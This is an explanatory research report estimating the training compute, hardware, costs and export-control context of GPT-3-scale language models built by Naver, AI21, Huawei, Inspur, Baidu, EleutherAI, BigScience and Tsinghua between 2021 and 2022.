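Estimates of the larger model's training compute differ by a factor of nearly ten. The Akronomicon, an online database of large models, listed the lower estimate, 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP, without a source. The higher estimate, about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, comes from applying the 6 × parameters × tokens rule to 560 billion tokens, which gives 6.9 × 10^23, and then rounding down to be cautious.

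Both estimates have problems. The lower one implies that Naver trained its largest model on only 44 billion tokens, less than a third of what the smaller models had processed when Kim and colleagues compared them. The higher one treats the size of Naver's text collection as the amount used in training. Naver later encouraged this reading by saying that HyperCLOVA was trained using over 560 billion tokens, but Kim and colleagues give 561.8 billion tokens as the size of the whole collection, from which they drew random samples for training. The longest run they report used 300 billion tokens.

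The table shows what different token counts would mean for a 204-billion-parameter model. The last column assumes that Naver's 1,024 GPUs ran at the same speed as they did for the 82-billion-parameter model.

| Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with GPT-3 | Days on Naver's cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 billion (implied by the lower estimate) | 5.4 × 10^22 | 17% | 10 |
| 150 billion | 1.8 × 10^23 | 58% | 33 |
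| 300 billion | 3.7 × 10^23 | 117% | 67 |
| 410 billion (implied by the higher estimate) | 5.0 × 10^23 | 159% | 91 |
| 560 billion | 6.9 × 10^23 | 218% | 124 |

All of these are possible given the hardware. Naver had more than seven months between starting the supercomputer in October and announcing the model in late May, although it also needed the machine for other models. A run on 300 billion tokens seems the best guess, because Naver used that number for the 82-billion-parameter model and OpenAI used it for GPT-3. The 204-billion-parameter model would pass the 10^23 floor with any run longer than about 82 billion tokens, or 18 days, and it probably did if Naver finished training it. Without published results, it is uncertain whether the model matched GPT-3, so the 82-billion-parameter model is better evidence of what Naver achieved.

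### AI21's rented GPUs

AI21 Labs announced Jurassic-1 Jumbo in August 2021. *Jurassic-1*, the company's white paper (Lieber, Sharir and colleagues, 2021), reports 178 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. By the usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training took 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, 2% more than GPT-3. AI21's own tests suggest that the two models were about equally good. Each averaged 66.7% accuracy on ten tasks with no examples in the input.

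According to a footnote in the white paper, training took "over 800 GPUs over many months". The paper does not name the type of GPU or the supplier. In VentureBeat's *AI21 Labs trains a massive language model to rival OpenAI's GPT-3*, Yoav Shoham, AI21's co-chief executive, mentioned only "hundreds" of GPUs on an unnamed public cloud.

AI21 got its GPUs from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The website of PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks, lists a case study on AI21's 178-billion-parameter model that names Amazon's P4d machines. The listing is dated 7 June 2021, two months before AI21 announced the model, so AI21 may have finished most of the training by then. *生成系 AI の学習向け Amazon EC2 の選択肢* (Watanabe, 2023), an AWS engineer's Japanese presentation on hardware for training AI, also says that AI21 used P4d machines and spread the training over hundreds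 of GPUs.

Each P4d machine has eight A100s, so 800 GPUs would be 100 machines. Each GPU has 40 gigabytes of memory, half as much as those Nvidia and Microsoft used for MT-NLG. By the usual method, Jurassic-1 Jumbo needed about as much memory as GPT-3, enough to fill 72 of these GPUs. AI21 reduced the memory needed on each GPU by dividing the optimizer's state among the copies of the model. Each machine's network connection runs at 400 gigabits per second, so a start-up could rent a network as fast, by this measure, as OpenAI's.

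The hardware also affected the model's shape. AI21's researchers relied on a theory that a model of this size works best with around 80 layers, but they chose 76. They had to divide the layers into pipeline stages with equal work, and choose matrix sizes that the GPUs handle efficiently and that split evenly between chips.

### What AI21 probably paid

AI21 did not publish its bill, but the daily cost can be estimated from the GPU count and Amazon's list price. Watanabe puts the 2023 price of a P4d machine at $32.77 an hour without a long-term commitment. At that rate, 100 machines cost about $78,600 a day. It is not known how many days AI21 needed them.

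A speed test by AWS helps to narrow this down. On 120 P4d machines, a model with 175 billion parameters processed 32 samples a second. If each sample had 2,048 tokens, the length GPT-3 used, each GPU ran at 72 teraFLOP/s, or 23% utilization. AWS's forecast that 240 machines would finish training in 25 days supports this assumption. At twice the measured speed, and with samples of that length, they would process about 283 billion tokens in that time, close to GPT-3's 300 billion.

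At 72 teraFLOP/s per GPU, 800 GPUs would have trained Jurassic-1 Jumbo in 65 days for $5.1 million. The table compares this estimate with estimates under three other assumptions. VentureBeat reported that AI21 had raised $34.5 million in venture capital by the time it announced the model, and the last column gives the cost as a share of that sum.

| Assumption | TeraFLOP/s per GPU | Days on 800 GPUs | Cost at list price | Share of funds raised |
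|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed projected by Narayanan and colleagues, without repeats | 105 | 44 | $3.5 million | 10% |
| Speed in AWS's test | 72 | 65 | $5.1 million | 15% |
| Speed of Naver's 82-billion model | 62 | 74 | $5.9 million | 17% |
| Six months' continuous rental | 25 | 183 | $14.4 million | 42% |

The white paper's "many months" suggests a longer period than 65 days. Six months of continuous work on 800 GPUs would mean an average utilization of only 8%. That is possible if AI21 lost much of the time to problems such as the hardware failures and numerical overflows that Lieber and colleagues mention. The phrase may instead include test runs and preparation, for which AI21 need not have rented all 800 GPUs. The company also trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters, but this added only about 4% to the compute if it too processed 300 billion tokens.

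AI21 may have paid less than these figures, because cloud providers usually give discounts for long rental commitments, but its actual discount, if any, is unknown. The table also covers only GPU rental. The $34.5 million was everything the company had raised since its founding in 2017, and that money also had to pay for staff and for developing an earlier product. A final run costing $5 million or $6 million was therefore a very large expense for AI21, but the company could afford it without a sponsor or a new round of investment.

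Buying the hardware would have been much harder. One hundred servers at $199,000 each would have cost $19.9 million, or 58% of AI21's funds, not including a network to connect them. For the same money, the company could have rented 100 P4d machines at list price for 253 days. Renting was therefore cheaper for a single run of two or three months, as long as Amazon had enough connected machines available.

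By this calculation, buying was cheaper for Naver. Renting 140 machines at Amazon's price for the same 253 days, a little over eight months, would have cost as much as buying the servers. Naver used its cluster for longer than that. Kang reports that nearly a year after the installation, the company was also using it to develop a large Japanese language model.

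## What hardware did Chinese developers use, and did they reach GPT-3's training compute?

In 2021, Chinese developers announced three dense models with more parameters than GPT-3: PanGu-α from Huawei and its partners in April, Yuan 1.0 from the server maker Inspur in October, and ERNIE 3.0 Titan from the search company Baidu in December. Each team had access to roughly 2,000 accelerators, about twice as many as Naver had. Yuan 1.0 used about 15% less training compute than GPT-3 but still passed the 10^23 FLOP minimum for a GPT-3-like model. PanGu-α probably fell short of the minimum, and Baidu published too little to show whether ERNIE 3.0 Titan reached it.

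Clusters of this size were rare in China. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) surveyed 26 Chinese models released between 2020 and 2022. The largest cluster it lists for the other 2021 models has 512 chips. Sparse models such as Wu Dao 2.0 and Alibaba's M6 had far more parameters than GPT-3, but their counts are not comparable with those of dense models.

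### PanGu-α and Huawei's Ascend chips

Huawei developed PanGu-α with Peking University, the start-up Recurrent AI and Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state-backed research institute in Shenzhen. According to *PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2021), they did so partly because OpenAI offered only limited access to GPT-3, through an online service, and had trained it mainly on English. The team trained the largest version, which has 207 billion parameters, on 2,048 Ascend 910 processors. Huawei designed these chips and wrote MindSpore, the software that ran the training.

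On paper, the Ascend 910 was about as fast as Nvidia's best chip of the time, the A100. *Compute-intensive models*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, uses a peak speed of 320 teraFLOP/s for it, slightly above the A100's 312. Its memory was smaller, at about 32 gigabytes. At the usual estimate of 16 bytes per parameter, PanGu-α needed 3.3 terabytes of memory, enough to fill 104 of these chips before counting intermediate results.

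Huawei spread each copy of the model over 128 chips. These sat in 16 servers that formed a pipeline, with each server holding 4 of the 64 layers and splitting the matrices among its eight chips. The full cluster held 16 such copies, each working on different text. Nvidia and Microsoft arranged MT-NLG in much the same way later that year. In MindSpore, a developer only had to mark how to split each operation, and the software worked out what data the chips needed to exchange. Huawei released this part of MindSpore as open source, so other teams with Ascend chips did not have to write their own.

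Partway through the run, the team moved half of the chips to other experiments and finished training on the remaining 1,024. Prediction error was still falling when training stopped, and Zeng and colleagues called their models "under-trained".

### Did PanGu-α process 40 billion tokens or 409 billion?

The PanGu-α paper contains two very different answers. Its table of training settings lists 130,000 steps with 2,048 passages each, followed by another 130,000 steps with 1,024 passages each. Every passage has 1,024 tokens, so the total is:

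130,000 × (2,048 + 1,024) × 1,024 ≈ 4.09 × 10^11 tokens

At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, this gives 5.1 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1.6 times GPT-3's total. But the paper's graph of training error against the number of tokens stops at roughly 40 billion tokens for this model. If training ended there, the compute would be 5.1 × 10^22 FLOP, about a sixth of GPT-3's and half the minimum for a GPT-3-like model.

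Other sources support the lower figure. Ding and Xiao report that the team stopped training after 40 billion tokens. *Yuan 1.0* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), Inspur's paper on its own model, gives PanGu-α's compute as 796.3 petaflop/s-days, which implies about 43 billion tokens by the paper's formula. *Compute-intensive models* has no entry for PanGu-α around 5 × 10^23 FLOP, the compute implied by the step counts. But these sources add little independent evidence because they may all rely on the same graph.

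An extra zero in each of the table's step counts would explain the conflict. The run would then have had 26,000 steps and processed 40.9 billion tokens, which agrees with the graph. The mistake is more likely to be in the table than in the graph, because people type tables by hand, while software normally draws such graphs from the records of the run.

However, another table in the paper supports the higher figure. It lists how many tokens the team had from each source and how many times training went through them. Multiplying the two gives the tokens processed:

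| Source | Tokens available (billion) | Passes | Tokens processed (billion) | Share implied by passes | Share stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (web pages) | 176.2 | 0.85 | 150 | 47% | 63% |
| Public datasets | 25.8 | 3.65 | 94 | 30% | 10% |
| News | 19.8 | 2.2 | 44 | 14% | 8% |
| Encyclopedias | 5.8 | 3 | 17 | 5% | 7% |
| Books | 30.9 | 0.41 | 13 | 4% | 12% |
| Total | 258.5 | | 318 | | |

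The public datasets alone would account for 94 billion tokens, more than twice the total in the graph. But this table also has errors, because the shares in its last two columns should match and do not.

The lower figure also implies an oddly short run. If the Ascend chips reached 30% utilization, as DeepMind's TPUs did for Gopher, training on 40.9 billion tokens would have taken about four days, and a team seems unlikely to give up half of its chips partway through such a short run. Training on 409 billion tokens would have taken 40 days, so sharing the chips would make more sense. The team had time for the longer run, since the latest web pages in its training data date from December 2020 and the paper came out at the end of April. However, utilization may have been much lower than 30%, in which case even the 40.9 billion tokens would have taken longer and giving up chips would be less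 strange.

The figure of 40 billion tokens is more likely, but the published evidence is inconclusive. A run on 409 billion tokens would have used more text and compute than GPT-3's, and Zeng and colleagues would have had good reason to mention that.

If the lower figure is right, the cluster was large enough for PanGu-α to match GPT-3's training compute. At 30% utilization, 2,048 Ascend chips could have trained the model on 300 billion tokens in 22 days. Ding and Xiao cite the early stop as evidence that a lack of compute held some Chinese models back. The PanGu-α paper describes a slightly different situation, in which the team had enough chips to finish training but needed half of them for other work.

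Even the higher figure would not show that PanGu-α performed as well as GPT-3. Zeng and colleagues ran their standard tests on versions with 2.6 billion and 13 billion parameters, but for the largest version they report perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token (lower is better). The largest version scored 15.59, compared with 17.69 for the 13-billion version. This comparison favors the larger model because the test text came from Common Crawl, which by the stated shares supplied 63% of the larger model's training text but only 10% of the smaller one's.

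### Yuan 1.0 took less compute than GPT-3

Inspur's published figures make Yuan 1.0 look slightly bigger than GPT-3 in compute as well as in parameters. Wu and colleagues give 4,095 petaflop/s-days for Yuan and 3,640 for GPT-3. But they calculated the two numbers differently. For Yuan they used

8 × tokens × parameters / (8.64 × 10^19)

where the 8 includes the second forward pass. OpenAI's figure for GPT-3 uses the usual 6. On the same basis, Yuan's compute is:

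6 × (245.73 × 10^9) × (180 × 10^9) ≈ 2.65 × 10^23 FLOP

This is 3,072 petaflop/s-days, or 85% of GPT-3's total. Yuan had 40% more parameters than GPT-3 but processed 40% fewer tokens.

Later surveys repeated the larger number. *Compute-intensive models* lists 3.54 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 4,095 petaflop/s-days converted into operations, because Epoch AI enters a paper's own compute figure whenever there is one. Ding and Xiao's table lists 4.10 × 10^23 FLOP, which is too high even for 4,095 petaflop/s-days. Someone appears to have multiplied 4,095 by 10^20 instead of 8.64 × 10^19.

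Inspur trained Yuan on 2,128 GPUs and came close to GPT-3's training compute. Wu and colleagues do not name the GPU model, but they report that the cluster held steady at 45% of its peak speed. If this speed includes repeated operations, as their compute figure does, utilization was 34%, and the run would have taken about 14 days on A100s or 34 days on V100s. Wu and colleagues repeat the common but uncertain claim that GPT-3 needed 10,000 GPUs, about five times as many as Inspur used, and conclude that most researchers could not train a model in the same way.

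Inspur achieved this high utilization partly by choosing the model's shape and batch size to suit the cluster. Each copy of the model occupied 304 GPUs, with eight GPUs sharing each layer and 38 stages in the pipeline. Adding more layers would have lengthened the pipeline and increased idle time, so the team favoured wider layers over more layers. It also used large batches of 3,360 passages, or 6.9 million tokens, but stayed below 10 million tokens because larger batches can make training unstable.

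The pipeline formula from the MT-NLG paper shows how much this helped. Inspur had seven copies of the model, so each copy processed 480 passages per step, one at a time. Pipeline efficiency was 480 / (480 + 37), or 93%, compared with 82% for MT-NLG on 420 servers. The team based its method on published work, including Nvidia's papers on Megatron-LM.

It is harder to judge whether Yuan performed as well as GPT-3, because Inspur tested it in Chinese. Wu and colleagues list a final training error of 1.64 for Yuan, 1.73 for GPT-3 and 2.49 for PanGu-α. These numbers are not comparable, because error per token depends on the language and on how the developer divides text into tokens.

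Comparisons between Chinese models are more useful. On WebQA, a test in which a model answers questions without looking anything up, Yuan averaged 40.5 points. ERNIE 3.0, an earlier Baidu model with 10 billion parameters, scored 30.7, and PanGu-α scored 9.8. The PanGu-α score is probably for one of the smaller versions, since Huawei's paper reports no such results for the largest. Inspur also asked people to tell Yuan's writing from human writing. The 83 respondents were right 49% of the time, no better than guessing, but they saw only 24 of the model's texts, which the researchers had picked.

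### ERNIE 3.0 Titan ran on two kinds of chip

Baidu trained ERNIE 3.0 Titan, a model with 260 billion parameters, on its own V100s and on Ascend 910s at Peng Cheng Laboratory. *ERNIE 3.0 Titan* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2021) does not give the number of V100s. Baidu's speed tests on the Ascend cluster used up to 1,920 chips. The paper describes how Baidu adapted its PaddlePaddle software to each cluster, but does not make clear whether the two clusters ever trained the model at the same time.

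The two types of chip came with different software for basic calculations, for communication between chips and for scheduling. Baidu had to make PaddlePaddle work with both, while Huawei's software was still changing quickly. The Ascend chips were fast at calculations with 2-byte numbers but had two weaknesses that mattered for this model:

- They slowed down when the size of a matrix varied from one calculation to the next, which is common in language models because passages differ in length. Baidu rewrote these calculations to use fixed sizes.
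- They took longer than GPUs to start each operation, which wastes a lot of time in small layers. ERNIE 3.0 Titan has some layers that are only 768 numbers wide, next to main layers with a width of 12,288. Baidu divided the layers among the Ascend chips differently so that the small ones did not hold up the pipeline.

With the new division of layers, training ran 2.19 times as fast on 480 chips as it had on 392. The number of chips rose by only 22%, so each chip did about 1.8 times as much useful work. For this model, better software sped up training as much as an 80% larger cluster would have. A team that ran its GPU code on the same chips would have missed that gain.

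Baidu also had to handle faults such as memory errors and sudden drops in communication speed. It added features to PaddlePaddle that automatically replace a faulty machine and restart training from a saved copy of the model.

The hardware also limited the model's shape. Baidu found that wider layers would make the output part of the model too large for one server with eight 32-gigabyte chips. Instead, the team added parameters by enlarging the feed-forward network in each layer to 16 times the layer's width. The usual ratio, which PanGu-α follows, is 4.

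### ERNIE 3.0 Titan's compute is unknown

Published estimates for ERNIE 3.0 Titan differ by a factor of 25, and none of them comes from a record of the run. One source of confusion is a sentence in Baidu's paper about training for 28 days on 2,048 V100s. Sun and colleagues were describing GPT-3 there, to show how demanding such a model is. They divided GPT-3's 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP by the speed of 2,048 V100s at half of their peak:

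3.14 × 10^23 / (2,048 × 62.5 × 10^12) ≈ 2.45 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 28 days

Half of peak speed was optimistic. At the speed OpenAI reported for its V100s, the same job would take 72 days.

Ding and Xiao treat the 28 days as Baidu's estimate for ERNIE 3.0 Titan and conclude that the model used about as much compute as GPT-3. But their table lists only 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP. *Compute-intensive models* gives a much higher figure, 1.04 × 10^24, assuming that Baidu trained on 668 billion tokens. The database derives that number from the size of Baidu's text collection, 4 terabytes, at 167 million words per gigabyte. Like the higher estimate for HyperCLOVA, this calculation assumes that the developer trained on the whole text collection. The words-per-gigabyte rate may also be wrong, since the database's entry for Yuan 1.0 gives 167 million for English and 333 million for Chinese.

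The table shows how many tokens each estimate implies. The last column assumes that Baidu used 1,920 Ascend chips at 30% utilization and no V100s.

| Estimate | Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens implied | Days on 1,920 Ascend 910s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and Xiao, table | 4.2 × 10^22 | 27 billion | 3 |
| Minimum for a GPT-3-like model | 1.0 × 10^23 | 64 billion | 6 |
| Ding and Xiao, text (GPT-3's compute) | 3.1 × 10^23 | 201 billion | 20 |
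| *Compute-intensive models* | 1.04 × 10^24 | 668 billion | 65 |

Baidu therefore had enough hardware to match GPT-3's training compute. Even at 10% utilization, the Ascend chips alone would have taken about two months. But Sun and colleagues wrote in December 2021 that ERNIE 3.0 Titan was "still in training" and that their test results came from an insufficiently trained version. The model may have passed 10^23 FLOP by then or later.

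ERNIE 3.0 Titan is also hard to count as a GPT-3-like model. GPT-3 learned only to predict the next token, while ERNIE 3.0 Titan also learned to fill in missing words, put shuffled sentences in order and use a database of facts. Even if its total training compute were known, only part of that compute would have gone into predicting the next token. Sun and colleagues report that it beat the best earlier models on 68 sets of Chinese language tests, but this does not show how it compared with GPT-3.

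### What the state supplied

Peng Cheng Laboratory contributed to two of the three models: it was a partner in PanGu-α and supplied computing power for ERNIE 3.0 Titan. According to Ding and Xiao, the laboratory dates from March 2018 and is sponsored by a provincial-level government. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, says the provincial government owns it. The laboratory now leads work with Huawei on a network to share computing power across the country.

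Ding and Xiao see such laboratories as a change in how China funds research. The government had usually awarded grants through its national science foundation. Through Peng Cheng and similar institutes in Beijing and Hangzhou, it began bringing together companies, universities and public money, and often funded or built models directly. This approach suits large models because an ordinary research grant would not cover a cluster of 2,000 chips.

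State help may have mattered even to a company as large as Baidu. Ding and Xiao list 384 V100s for its 10-billion-parameter ERNIE 3.0. If Baidu could spare no more than that for the larger model, matching GPT-3's training compute would have taken over a year at the speed per chip that OpenAI achieved. With Peng Cheng's chips, it would have taken weeks. But Baidu may well have had many more V100s available, so the laboratory's help may only have saved time or money. Inspur appears to have trained Yuan 1.0 without state support.

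### Which chips could China buy or make in 2020 and 2021?

Ding and Xiao found that Nvidia's V100s and A100s were the most common chips for training Chinese models. American export rules let most Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best chips in these years, and Baidu and Inspur could order V100s and A100s without a licence. In August 2022, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell A100s to China, and wider controls on advanced chips followed in October.

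Huawei, by contrast, had been on the US Commerce Department's Entity List since May 2019, which meant that American suppliers needed a licence to sell to it. The department added some Chinese AI companies, including SenseTime, that October. In May 2020 it also restricted chips that Huawei designed and foreign factories made with American technology. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactured the Ascend 910, stopped supplying Huawei in mid-September 2020.

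Chinese factories could not take over production of the Ascend 910 at the time. The chip needed a 7-nanometre process, and SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, was not yet producing such chips in quantity. In December 2020 the United States also put SMIC on the Entity List and adopted a policy of refusing licences for equipment needed only for the most advanced processes.

Huawei could still use the Ascend chips it had, and the 2,048 that trained PanGu-α were probably made before the cut-off. But it could not easily replace or add to them, which may be one reason the team had to share its cluster. So in 2021, US rules limited the supply of Chinese-designed chips more than that of American ones.

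In *PanGu-Σ*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe Huawei's next large model, a sparse model with 1.085 trillion parameters. They estimate that training it in the ordinary way would take more than 1,000 Ascend 910 chips, but they used 512 by moving the optimizer's state from the chips to the servers' ordinary memory. Moving data back and forth slowed training badly at first, so they changed the software to update only the parameters in use. The run still lasted about 100 days. Ren and colleagues write that the main barrier to training such models is often the number of accelerators available.

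Ascend chips now train far larger models. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Pangu Ultra took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, 35 times as much as GPT-3. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* notes that Huawei has designed a system to link up to 8,192 of its newer Ascend 950 chips. According to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Nvidia's advantage remains greatest in training, while Huawei competes better in running finished models.

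## Who fell short or came late, and was lack of compute the reason?

All the developers described so far could buy, rent or borrow hundreds or thousands of chips and had people who knew how to use them. We cannot tell from their success whether the chips or the people were harder to get, because a group that lacked either would not be among them. We can learn more from the groups that failed or came late. If a skilled group without chips fell short, and similar groups succeeded once someone gave them chips, it probably fell short for lack of compute. If a company came late despite having plenty of chips, something else delayed it.

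The main earlier study of these cases is Ben Cottier's 2022 *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, published by Rethink Priorities. Cottier counted 13 models comparable to GPT-3, including GPT-3 itself, made public by September 2022. Cottier was 85% confident that no university, independent group, very small company or state laboratory had produced one entirely on its own.

### EleutherAI trained on donated chips

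EleutherAI, an independent research collective, set out to replicate GPT-3 and give the result away. It had no cluster of its own, so it depended on companies with a reason to lend it chips.

The first was Google, whose TensorFlow Research Cloud programme gave researchers free use of TPUs. A student who had used the programme to copy GPT-2 told the researcher Toby Shevlane that Google wanted to test its systems and to see more papers that relied on TPUs. EleutherAI used free TPUs to produce GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, in 2021. If GPT-J processed as many tokens as GPT-3, its training took about 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP, or 3% of GPT-3's total. The programme did not offer enough chips to train a model of GPT-3's size.

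CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, then offered EleutherAI Nvidia GPUs. It planned to rent the GPUs to customers who trained large models, but none of its staff had experience training such models. Connor Leahy, a co-founder of EleutherAI, told Shevlane that under the deal CoreWeave would buy the hardware, EleutherAI would test it and work out what large-scale training needed, and EleutherAI could train a model on it and release the model for free. EleutherAI spent none of its own money on compute.

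The result was GPT-NeoX-20B, a dense model with 20 billion parameters, which finished training in January 2022. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, report that they used twelve servers with eight A100s each. That is 96 GPUs, less than a tenth of the number that Naver used. The run had 150,000 steps, each with 1,538 passages of 2,048 tokens, which makes 472 billion tokens. Its training compute was therefore:

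6 × (20 × 10^9) × (472 × 10^9) ≈ 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP

This is 18% of GPT-3's total and a little over half of the 10^23 FLOP minimum for a GPT-3-like model. Cottier gives a higher figure, 9.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and at one point describes it as roughly three times GPT-3's compute, when it is actually about a third. The figure also looks too high, since it would require 775 billion tokens, and the run's settings give only 7.6 × 10^22 FLOP even counting a repeated forward pass.

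### EleutherAI used its GPUs well

At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, the model needed 320 gigabytes of memory, the full capacity of the eight 40-gigabyte GPUs in one server. That left no room for intermediate results, so the team divided the optimizer state among the twelve copies of the model. Each copy then fitted in a single server, and the team needed the slower network between servers only to combine gradients.

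Black and colleagues report a steady speed of 117 teraFLOP/s per GPU. Their settings show that the software repeated the forward pass to save memory. If the reported speed includes the repeated operations, utilization was 28%, slightly better than Nvidia and Microsoft achieved with MT-NLG and well above Naver's 20%. EleutherAI's engineers made good use of the chips they had, though their task was easier because a model that fits in one server needs only a short pipeline.

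The paper has 17 authors, but Sid Black and Stella Biderman did most of the work. Biderman told Cottier that the group had already trained several models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and one with 6 billion, and had talked at length with researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Scarce compute affected many of the group's choices. The team didn't have enough compute to test different training settings at full size. It therefore chose the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the parameters, by taking a value between those OpenAI had published for two versions of GPT-3. In *Publication decisions for large language models*, another part of the study, Cottier estimates that having GPT-3's settings saved EleutherAI about two weeks, with a 90% interval of zero to six weeks. The team also found a mistake in its code that had slightly changed the model's design, but training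 was too far along to restart. Later tests on small models suggested that the mistake did no harm.

### Would more GPUs have been enough?

Black told Cottier that compute had become a bottleneck and that EleutherAI could probably have replicated GPT-3 if CoreWeave had offered more GPUs. CoreWeave's budget was limited, and chips were in short supply. After reading a sceptical draft of Cottier's study, Black put the chance that the group had the necessary skill at 40% to 50%. Cottier thought this was too confident, because the group would have faced new problems in a larger run. He still gave the group a better than 20% chance of success by February 2022 if it had had enough compute from the start.

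One participant has replied that the group did have enough compute and stopped partly to avoid speeding up the field. This motive is believable because Black and colleagues discuss the danger of accelerating AI research in their paper. They defend releasing GPT-NeoX-20B partly by arguing that it would contribute little to such research, and they warn that this argument depends on the circumstances of that release. A group with these worries might well have hesitated to train a much stronger model.

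But the claim about compute is hard to reconcile with the hardware. The table shows how long the 96 GPUs would have taken to complete larger runs at the speed they reached when training GPT-NeoX-20B, not counting repeated operations.

| Run | Training compute (FLOP) | Days on 96 A100s |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 5.7 × 10^22 | 78 |
| Minimum for a GPT-3-like model | 1.0 × 10^23 | 137 |
| GPT-3 | 3.15 × 10^23 | 433 |

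Matching GPT-3's compute would have taken the cluster more than 14 uninterrupted months. A model with 175 billion parameters would also have needed at least 2.8 of the cluster's 3.8 terabytes of memory, and would probably have run more slowly because each copy would have had to span many servers. To finish in the 78 days that GPT-NeoX-20B took, EleutherAI would have needed about 530 GPUs. The participant could be right only if the group had been offered a much larger cluster or was willing to occupy the existing one for over a year. Biderman's description of the group as "quite compute-constrained" also counts against the participant's account. The group had too few GPUs, though worry about speeding up the field may have made some members less eager to look for more.

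EleutherAI also lacked knowledge that would have reduced the compute it needed. In March 2022, DeepMind published evidence that developers were making their models too large and training them on too little text. Cottier used DeepMind's formula to calculate that a model with 15 billion parameters, trained on 1.17 trillion tokens, would have the same prediction error as GPT-3. Training it would take about 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP, a third of GPT-3's compute. EleutherAI's 96 GPUs could have done this in 144 days at the speed above.

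A research insight could have replaced about two thirds of the compute, but DeepMind did not publish it until two months after GPT-NeoX-20B finished training. The calculation behind this estimate predicts error, which is only loosely related to scores on particular tasks. EleutherAI would also have needed two and a half times as many training tokens as it used.

### A French grant paid for BLOOM

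BigScience was a research collaboration that began with the AI company Hugging Face and French language researchers. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) write in *BLOOM* that the project started after GENCI, a French public agency for scientific computing, awarded it about €3 million worth of time on the Jean Zay supercomputer. More than 1,200 people registered to take part, and hundreds contributed to the model, its training text or its tests.

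BLOOM has 176 billion parameters, almost the same number as GPT-3, and learned from text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. It processed 366 billion tokens:

6 × (176 × 10^9) × (366 × 10^9) ≈ 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP

This is 23% more than GPT-3's training compute. The run took about three and a half months on 384 A100s, with another 32 kept as spares. Le Scao and colleagues report 1,082,990 GPU-hours, which would be 117 days on 384 GPUs or 108 days on all 416. The second figure is closer to three and a half months, so the total probably includes the spares.

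Dividing BigScience's compute by its GPU time gives an average of 99 teraFLOP/s per GPU, or 32% utilization, even with idle reserve GPUs and breakdowns included. Most of the companies had lower utilization in 2021.

BLOOM shows that a group could match GPT-3 with fewer than 400 A100s, rather than a thousand, if it could keep them for a few months. The cost was also modest for a government. The grant works out at about €2.80 per GPU-hour if all of it paid for the final run. At Amazon's 2023 list price for A100s, the same hours would have cost about $4.4 million.

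BigScience received compute and also help from some of the people who knew its training software best. The software combined Nvidia's Megatron-LM with Microsoft's DeepSpeed, and the project's list of engineering contributors includes Deepak Narayanan and Mohammad Shoeybi, the first two names on the 2021 Megatron-LM paper, and Shaden Smith, the first name on the MT-NLG paper. Stas Bekman, who led much of the engineering at Hugging Face, told Cottier that the group running the training, which could draw on this help, had "probably three" people.

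An earlier failure at BigScience shows how better chips can make up for missing skill. In trial runs on V100s, training of the team's 104-billion-parameter models broke down and did not recover. Le Scao and colleagues suspect the number format. The 2-byte format they used on the V100s covers a narrow range of values, so large results overflow. A100s support a different 2-byte format that covers the same range as 4-byte numbers, though less precisely, and the instability disappeared when the team switched to it. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on V100s, so its engineers had found a way to keep training stable on the older chips. BigScience avoided the problem by using newer hardware.

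The final run went smoothly by comparison. One or two GPUs failed each week, but the software switched to reserve machines and restarted from copies of the model that it saved every three hours. A software bug and full disks caused stoppages of five to ten hours. Prediction error jumped only once, and the model soon recovered.

### GLM-130B began training ten days after it found a sponsor

A research group at Tsinghua University in Beijing built GLM-130B, a model of English and Chinese with 130 billion parameters. According to the model's announcement, Zhipu, a Chinese AI start-up, agreed to pay for the computing on 26 April 2022. The researchers tested for another week and started training on 6 May, on 96 servers with eight A100 GPUs each. They announced the finished model on 4 August.

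No team could prepare such a run from nothing in ten days, so the group must have had its software and training text almost ready before the money came. Chips were the last thing it lacked in the spring of 2022.

Zhipu supplied enough A100s to train GLM-130B with as much compute as GPT-3. A model with 130 billion parameters reaches GPT-3's training compute after about 400 billion tokens. At BLOOM's average speed, 768 A100s could process that many tokens in 48 days, and the group had 90 days between the start of training and the announcement. The researchers reported that GLM-130B beat GPT-3 by about one percentage point on MMLU, four on LAMBADA and nine on a selection of BIG-bench tasks. They had an incentive to choose tests that favored their model, so these results show that it was roughly as good as GPT-3, and perhaps better.

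BLOOM and GLM-130B make it likely that lack of compute had kept groups like these from matching GPT-3. Neither team had its own cluster, and both reached GPT-3's scale within months of getting access to one. But two things weaken this evidence. The French agencies and Zhipu presumably chose to support people who seemed able to finish the job, and many other university groups might have wasted the same chips. Both runs also took place in 2022, when a newcomer could learn from two years of published papers and free software. A group with the same grant in the summer of 2020 would have had to work out much more for itself.

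### Google had the chips but came late

Google did not clearly surpass GPT-3 until April 2022, 23 months after OpenAI described GPT-3, when it published PaLM, a dense model with 540 billion parameters. Google had already trained LaMDA with about as much compute as GPT-3 used, and its researchers were writing about LaMDA's underlying language model by September 2021. But when they tested that model without examples in the input, its average score appears to have been below GPT-3's.

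Google was less late than PaLM's publication date suggests. An employee of an AI company told Cottier that Google had probably held the model back for a couple of months, and Cottier estimates that Google needed about 18 months from GPT-3's publication to produce it. That is still much longer than DeepMind, which had produced a better model than GPT-3 within seven months, according to Rethink Priorities.

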